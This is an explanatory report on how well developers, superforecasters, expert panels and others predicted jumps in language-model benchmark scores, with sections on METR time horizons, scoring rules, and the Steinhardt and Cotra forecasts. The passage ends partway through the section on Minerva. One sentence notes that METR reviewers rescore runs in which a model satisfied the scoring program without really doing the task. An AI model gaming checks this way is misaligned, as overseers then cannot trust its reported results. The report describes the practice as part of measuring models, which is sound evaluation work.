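# How well AI developers and outsiders predicted jumps in language model capability

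## What was predicted, and who made the predictions

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of math problems from school competitions. They expected 12.7%, but the best published score by that date was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

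MATH is a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2021, academics, professional forecasters, survey panels and AI companies have predicted how much these models would improve by specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison matters most to people who prepare for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help, because they rely on forecasts to estimate how much time they have to prepare.

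The record bears on two questions. The first is whether the companies that train the leading models, whose staff see results before release, made better-calibrated predictions than outsiders. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The second is how useful a record made up largely of test scores is to someone preparing for a dangerous capability.

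### Benchmarks and the state of the art

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure AI systems. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, a 2021 model can be compared with a 2025 model, and forecasters can predict a specific score. The state of the art is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so one strong result from one laboratory can determine whether a forecast of it was right, regardless of how the typical model performs.

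*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and matched human performance on its harder successor in about another year. The team designed MMLU to stay difficult for longer. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and guessing yields 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question answering, scored 48.9%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the results of strong exam candidates where available and educated guesses for the rest.

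MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The problems are not multiple-choice, and a program checks whether the final answer matches exactly. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best model tested scored 6.9%. Its human comparison is rough, based on six university students who had an hour for 20 problems, without calculators, and scored between 40% and 90%. One of the two who scored 90% had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

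FrontierMath is much harder. The research institute Epoch AI runs it, and expert mathematicians wrote its 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Even so, the best scores came close to 90% in June 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page announced a further benchmark, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August.

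SWE-bench Verified measures programming with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request that a human programmer has since resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the programmer's change, and writes its own change. The model solves the problem only if the changed code passes tests that the model never sees.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) covers computer security with 40 tasks from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a secret string. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

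METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

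This number, which people often misread, measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model takes to do them. A model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The measure is less reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

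### Jumps in score, in ability and in public knowledge

A capability jump is a rise in the best measured performance much larger than the earlier trend implied for that period, so its size depends on the trend one draws. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend from smaller models to larger ones and calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% on the MATH benchmark. That is more than 500,000 billion billion times GPT-3's 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, and nobody could build a model that large, but a little over a year later a system scored 50.3%. The calculation assumed that only model size would change, and the team itself wrote that large gains would take new algorithms.

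The word "jump" covers three events that need not happen together.

Correcting a benchmark can raise scores even when the models haven't changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on the corrected version were higher across the board and the ranking of models hardly changed, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 88% on the hardest tier. Earlier in the year OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38% on that tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, but on the uncorrected problems. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both a better model and the corrections to the benchmark.

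SWE-bench Verified had some flaws that lowered scores and others that raised them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, which caused many correct solutions to fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks, evidently because the material had been in the model's training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

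Underlying ability is harder to measure, because it can be observed only through some test or use. On MMLU, three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 25% and 26%, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that scores on older and easier benchmarks rose more evenly with the size of the model. The largest version may have acquired a new ability, or the easier tests may have picked up a gradual improvement that MMLU was too hard to register. A jump can also be confined to one skill. Epoch AI's newsletter of June 2026 summarised the public evidence on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking: it was unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the trend in discovering security weaknesses, but it was a big jump in exploiting them.

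Outsiders who forecast the state of the art have to predict both what developers will be able to build and when they will reveal it, because public knowledge jumps when a developer publishes. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the contest's forecasts fell due, by coincidence as far as Steinhardt could learn. Had it come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, though the system would have been just as good at mathematics. The best known score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos in late March 2026, well before Epoch AI's June newsletter presented Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version, as Anthropic's newest model. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public.

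### The forecasters

Forecasters differ in what they can see and in what somebody selected them for.

A developer, or insider, is a person or team with access to unreleased results at a company that trains leading models. Companies hire these people to build models, not for their forecasting skill. Insiders can also have access to test problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and when GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had access to all 290 problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the lower-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others (52% against 42%), but lower on the top-tier problems open to OpenAI than on the rest of that tier (25% against 55%), so the scores give no clear sign of an advantage. A few outside evaluators have partial access. Epoch AI, for example, tested GPT-5.4 before its release.

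Outsiders are forecasters without access to unreleased models, such as academics, superforecasters and members of the public. Machine-learning researchers at universities count as outsiders, even though they know the methods and follow the literature. They rarely put predictions on record, as the blog Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023, so most of what is known about their expectations comes from surveys.

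Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly geopolitical. In the strict sense, most people who hold the title finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned it through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Many writers use the word more loosely. Planned Obsolescence applies it to everyone in Steinhardt's contest, whom Steinhardt calls professional forecasters. Steinhardt called the forecaster Eli Lifland a superforecaster in a post, and Lifland replied under it that he was not one in the trademarked sense.

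Tournaments often compare superforecasters with domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasting crowds are self-selected. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, 1,130 people entered the Spring 2026 Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* counts only 54 of them as high-participation forecasters. Other crowds lean towards a particular outlook. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its own readers and the social network X, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.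 Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, describes such views as fairly common among people concerned with AI safety, but they are not typical of the public or of academics.

### What "expert" means in the LEAP panel

In the largest standing panel, "expert" covers a mixed group of people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run this panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025, with surveys about once a month. The institute aimed to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside two comparison groups.

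| Group | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors; the rest include doctoral students and researchers outside universities |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors |
| AI policy specialists | 119 | 75 work at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Drawn from the list of the company Good Judgment |
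| Members of the public | about 1,400 | Mostly people who had taken an active part in earlier studies |

A median "expert" forecast from this panel combines the views of people who train models, people who study labour markets and people who write policy papers, and policy specialists are the largest group. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that each of the four groups counts equally. They also correct for who chose to reply. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, but reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results. The public sample is unusual even after weighting to match the US population, because most of its members had stayed in demanding earlier studies. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and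 the median member of the public 29.

The panel underrepresents staff of the leading AI laboratories, which limits its use for comparing insiders with outsiders. These staff were 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who answered. Weighting raises their share to 16%, but only by counting the same few answers more heavily, and it cannot supply the opinions of those who declined. The panel's four expert groups gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This does not show that insiders and outsiders agreed, because 56 of the 76 people in the industry group worked somewhere other than the five companies in the table. The technical reports that developers published with their models and their leaders' public statements are better evidence of what developers expected.

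## How to score a forecast of AI progress

A company's technical report, a superforecaster's probability and an academic's guess can be compared only if they are scored by the same rules. One forecast can illustrate these rules. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

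### Fixing the question

A grader first needs to know which version of the benchmark counts. In late January METR moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error, but the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 9 minutes to 4. Corrections can also change the figure. METR first put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours.

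The date in a forecast can mean the day a developer releases a model or the day somebody publishes its score. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it can publish the result much later. Cotra's question covered time horizons that METR had reported by midnight on 31 December, so a model released at Christmas would probably not count.

METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model use a computer and manages its steps. METR picks a suitable scaffold by trying out options on a small set of practice tasks, and it caps the time and the amount of text the model may use. A different scaffold or a larger budget could produce a different horizon, so anyone writing a question about "the best score" should specify which scaffolds and budgets are allowed.

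Finally, someone has to decide the outcome, which forecasters call resolving the question. For time horizons, METR does this, and it takes some judgement even though programs score the tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, and rescore them. METR also doesn't promise to test every leading model. In May, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A good question includes a rule for what happens if there is no usable measurement. When about a dozen METR employees forecast the horizon for the end of 2026, they put the chance of an unambiguous resolution at only around 60% on average.

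### From three numbers to a distribution

If Cotra had predicted only "24 hours", a result of 40 hours would be hard to grade, because it would be a bad miss if she was sure of 24 but unremarkable if she thought anything from 5 to 100 was likely. She gave three percentiles, which are enough to draw a whole probability distribution.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a natural choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The centre of the curve is ln 24, or about 3.18. In any bell curve the 20th and 80th percentiles lie 0.84 standard deviations either side of the centre, which gives the standard deviation:

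$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 40 - \ln 15}{2 \times 0.84} \approx 0.58$$

The lower half of her forecast alone would give a standard deviation of 0.56 in the natural log of the horizon, and the upper half 0.61, so the curve fits her numbers well. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the horizon by about 1.8. The fitted curve gives a 76% chance that the horizon is above 16 hours and a 90% chance that it is between about 9 and 63 hours.

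The upper end is partly guesswork. Cotra's full 80th-percentile answer was that the horizon would be too long for METR to measure precisely, and that it would actually be probably around 40 hours. She didn't say how likely 60 or 100 hours was, so any probability for those values comes from the lognormal shape.

### Calibration and scoring rules

As a formula, calibration requires that, for every probability $p$ a forecaster states:

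$$\Pr(\text{event happens} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

Checking whether a forecaster is calibrated takes many forecasts. In January Cotra also listed five tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, and gave each about an 80% chance of being something AI systems could do by the end of the year. If the five are independent and 80% is right, she has a 74% chance of getting at least four. If the true chance for each is only 60%, she still has a 34% chance of getting at least four, so five tasks provide little evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated or overconfident.

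Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A scoring rule rewards calibration and also rewards a forecaster for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. The two standard rules for yes-or-no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. With $p_i$ for the stated probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

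$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Cotra's curve gives a 76% chance that the horizon will exceed 16 hours. If it does, her Brier score on that question is 0.06 and her log score is 0.27. If it doesn't, they are 0.58 and 1.43. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Someone who gives 99.7% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 5.8, on a scale with no maximum.

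Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score this takes one line. If she believes the chance is $q$ and says $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p=q$. The plain distance between $p$ and the outcome, which looks like a reasonable score, fails the test: a forecaster who believes 60% would do best by saying 100%.

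*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses a family of "elementary" scores, one for each threshold $q$. Each score judges a forecast by how well it would serve someone who acts only if the forecast is above $q$. The penalty is $q$ for a false alarm and $1-q$ for a missed event. Every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty for a missed event is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, which better suits someone guarding against a dangerous capability.

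The log score extends to a whole distribution. If $\sigma$ is the forecast's standard deviation on the log scale, and the result is $z$ standard deviations from the median, the score is $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})+z^2/2$. A result of 24 hours would give Cotra 0.38, and a result of 100 hours would give her about 3.4. A less confident forecaster with the same median and a standard deviation of 1 would get 0.92 and 1.9. Lower scores are better, so confidence improves the score when the result is near the median and worsens it when the result is far away.

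Many forecasters give only a range, and a grader can then use interval coverage, the share of ranges that contain the result. For ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and results $x_i$:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{l_i\le x_i\le u_i\}$$

where the bold 1 counts 1 if the result is in the range and 0 otherwise. Ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the result 60% of the time. Coverage can't stand alone, since a forecaster could reach 60% by giving absurdly wide ranges on six questions and absurdly narrow ones on the other four. *From Control to Treatment* (2026), a statistics paper on forecasting, therefore pairs coverage with the average length of the intervals.

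### Bias and baselines

None of these scores tells a grader whether a forecaster expects too much or too little. Signed bias does. It is the average of forecast minus result, with the plus and minus signs kept:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-x_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the median forecast. For time horizons or revenues, $\ln m_i-\ln x_i$ is better, because being wrong by a factor of two then counts the same at 2 hours as at 20. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, a grader should calculate bias separately for each kind of question. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on AI companies' revenue, which she put at about \$17 billion a year when it was \$30.5 billion. Averaging the two would have made her look unbiased. The revenue miss came partly from a bad starting figure. She had multiplied the 2024 figure supplied with the question,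 about \$4.5 billion, but another estimate put 2024 revenue at about \$6.4 billion.

A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline assumes no change. When Cotra made her forecast, the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the no-change baseline predicts the same figure for December. Under her curve, a result that low had about a 0.3% chance.

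The existing trend is a harder baseline to beat. If the horizon starts at $x_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $T$ months it is $x_0\times 2^{T/d}$. Cotra extrapolated the trend from 2019 to 2025, in which horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and got somewhat less than 20 hours. She then raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster.

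The growth rate of models' time horizons depends on which years one measures. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold a year before 2024. Projecting Opus 4.5's horizon one year ahead gives about 14 hours at the slower rate and about 48 hours at the faster one. A grader who chooses the rate after seeing the result can therefore make the same forecast look bold or timid.

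On a log scale, the no-change prediction would be closer than Cotra's median if the result came in below about 11 hours. A 20-hour trend forecast would be closer than her median below about 22 hours, and the fast trend would be closer above about 34. Her median therefore beats all three baselines only if the result falls in the narrow range between about 22 and 34 hours, though her full distribution can still earn a good score if the result falls outside it. To compare distributions, a grader also has to give each baseline a spread, for example from the size of the trend's past errors.

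### Percentage points and log-odds

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which can't go below 0 or above 100. As models improve, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump.

Log-odds undo this effect. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

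$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each row below is one equal step up in log-odds.

| Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |

A forecaster who saw a score rise from 1.8% to 4.7% and expected another 3 points would miss badly at every step up to the middle of the table, even though the pace had not changed.

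The S-curve explains only part of the miss in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters expected 12.7% on the MATH benchmark and the result was 50.3%. Measured from the original paper's 6.9%, the actual gain was more than seven times the predicted gain in percentage points, and nearly four times in log-odds (2.61 against 0.67). The same comparison is useful for any claimed capability jump.

METR's time horizons rest on log-odds too. In its basic model, a system's log-odds of completing a task fall in a straight line as the human time $t$ doubles:

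$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the system's ability and $\beta$ is how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, the time at which the right-hand side is zero. If the line is straight and $\beta$ is the same for every system, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor.

To test the straight line, Nguyen and Fithian fitted curved models to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curves were nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, the curved models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

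The corrections weaken METR's trend less than it might seem, because they are concentrated in systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the straight and curved versions nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their own estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's plot may well be a good record of ability even where its estimates in hours are poor.

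### METR's measurements against Cotra's forecast

By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. That is the 12th percentile on Cotra's fitted curve, but the question still had ten months to run, so the estimate was better evidence of the pace of progress than of the final result. Starting from 12 hours, even a doubling every seven months would give about 32 hours by the end of the year, and a doubling every four months would give about 68.

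The measurement itself was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers nearly all of Cotra's forecast.

| Time horizon | What it stands for | Share of Cotra's January curve below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 hours | No change from Opus 4.5 | 0.3% |
| 5.3 hours | Low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 12 hours | Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12% |
| 16 hours | Limit of reliable measurement, as of May | 24% |
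| 20 hours | Upper end of Cotra's trend baseline | 38% |
| 48 hours | Fast trend, 10 times a year | 88% |
| 66 hours | High end of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 96% |
| 100 hours | Cotra's revised guess, at the least | 99.3% |

If METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is treated as a normal distribution on the log scale, its standard deviation is about 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Cotra's forecast, so the measurement was slightly less precise than the forecast. About three-quarters of the probability in her forecast also lay above METR's 16-hour limit. If a grader treats METR's published figure as exact, the forecast's score will depend partly on luck.

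The way to account for this measurement error depends on what the question is about. If it is about the number METR publishes, the forecaster should widen her distribution to include METR's error. This raises the standard deviation to about 0.87 and the chance of a result above 100 hours from 0.7% to about 5%. If the question is about the model's true horizon, the grader should score the forecast at many values across the measurement's uncertainty and average the scores.

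Even a wide interval can leave out some of the error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's calculation without treating the human completion times as exact, and the intervals grew by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, enough to turn 12 hours into 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so a forecast of the growth rate is easier to grade than a forecast of the horizon in hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that remains untested.

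On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She relied more on the results for individual tasks than on the 12-hour figure. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Other AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

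Cotra also doubted that hours would remain a meaningful measure for tasks that long. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but a project lasting months can usually be split into pieces of a few weeks or less. An AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up, though Cotra expects this to work only partly. Nguyen and Fithian give a similar warning on statistical grounds. The existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability would produce an enormous gain in hours.

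METR's next major update came on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks estimated to take people far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

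The new tasks let METR measure horizons longer than 16 hours, but December's horizon will be based on a different mix of tasks from January's 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra had expected METR to add tasks and accepted that this would change the mix somewhat, so the new version is a fair basis for resolving her question, though a weaker one for calculating how many times the horizon multiplied during 2026. The question stays open until 31 December. The evidence so far suggests the result will be above her median, and how far above will depend a good deal on which tasks METR chooses.

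### Where grading goes wrong

The outcomes of AI forecast questions are often correlated, and a grader who treats the questions as independent tests will be far too confident in the result. About a week after Cotra registered her 2025 forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised the best known scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. This single surprise affected two of her questions. If $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry roughly as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, five questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry less information than two independent questions.

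METR's own data have the same feature. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs of one system on one task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The real share is 83%, so a sixth run on the same task adds little information to the first five. The 228 tasks also fall into only 79 families of similar tasks, and they use the family as the unit when calculating margins of error.

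Early grading creates a subtler bias, because a prediction that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true at any time before then but can't fail until the year is over. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 50% chance each of happening by that deadline, and five of them do. If two have happened by the end of 2026, someone who grades only the settled questions will see that both came true and conclude that she underestimates progress, even though her ten forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

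Cotra's March review was reasonable, but a review written before the deadline can show only that a forecast was too low, not that it was too high. If Opus 4.6 had scored 6 hours, nobody could have said in March that a forecast of 24 hours by December was too high. People write early reviews mostly when progress has been fast, so a collection of them will be full of underestimates. The fix is to grade each question only after its deadline, whatever happens before then. Someone who can't wait can ask forecasters for a probability for each year and grade the years that are over.

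Some outcomes depend on opinion. Cotra let friends who know current AI well judge the hard-to-test items on her task list. This works for a personal record but less well for a contest. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, faced a harder case. Its survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked members what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each as the closest to reality. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

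Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert could be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has. The critics also pointed out that the scenario closest to reality need not come true in full. The institute accepted both points and changed the wording of its report. The answers can still be scored as forecasts of a vote, by how many percentage points they miss. A Brier score would treat them as probabilities, which the experts never gave. The result of the vote will also depend on who is still on the panel in 2030.

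The last common fault is that forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. Checking coverage over many questions reveals this, and a forecaster's revisions can give an early hint. Seven weeks after her January forecast, Cotra's best guess was above 100 hours, an outcome that had less than a 1% chance under the lognormal curve fitted to that forecast. A distribution with a fatter upper tail could pass through the same three percentiles and make 100 hours much less surprising, so the choice of a lognormal may be part of the problem. But one new model moved her best guess from 24 hours to more than 100, which suggests that her January range left too little room for a fast year.

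## Forecasting contests on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

Steinhardt's contest began the longest continuous record of forecasts about language models. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to how accurate their probabilities are. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can classify short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still recognise images altered to fool it.

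### The first year's results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

MATH and MMLU scores were both higher than forecast and fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. With four well-calibrated, independent forecasts, two or more results would fall outside their 90% intervals about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together, so the two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests. The forecasters were close on video and slightly too high on altered images. The slower than expected progress on altered images worried Steinhardt because resistance to such tampering matters for safety.

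DeepMind's Gopher model passed the MMLU forecast for June 2022 six months early, scoring 60.0% in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022. The forecasters had expected a gain of about 8 points over UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the best score in the original MMLU paper, but the actual gain was nearly 19 points.

The result on MATH depended on a single system, Google's Minerva. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) dates the Minerva paper to 29 June 2022, a day earlier than Steinhardt does. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%.

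Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. The prize money was \$5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about \$20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Two other forecasts suggest that these problems explain little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, had not reached the width limit on that question and thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had also paid about \$2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH record in 2026, made with software that had no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The width limit is a better explanation for the miss on MMLU, where Lifland saw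 a 40% chance that it was the reason the result fell outside his 90% interval.

Machine-learning researchers probably expected even less. In August 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far too hard for models. Steinhardt believed he expected faster progress than the typical researcher in his field, but he couldn't check this because hardly anyone else had registered a prediction.

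### How Minerva reached 50%

According to Google Research's *Minerva*, Google built the model by further training PaLM, its language model with 540 billion parameters, on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Earlier web datasets had often filtered out mathematical notation, but Google's team kept it.

The team also changed how Minerva answered questions. They showed it four solved problems with the reasoning written out, and Minerva then wrote out its own reasoning before giving an answer. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, lets a model work out an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

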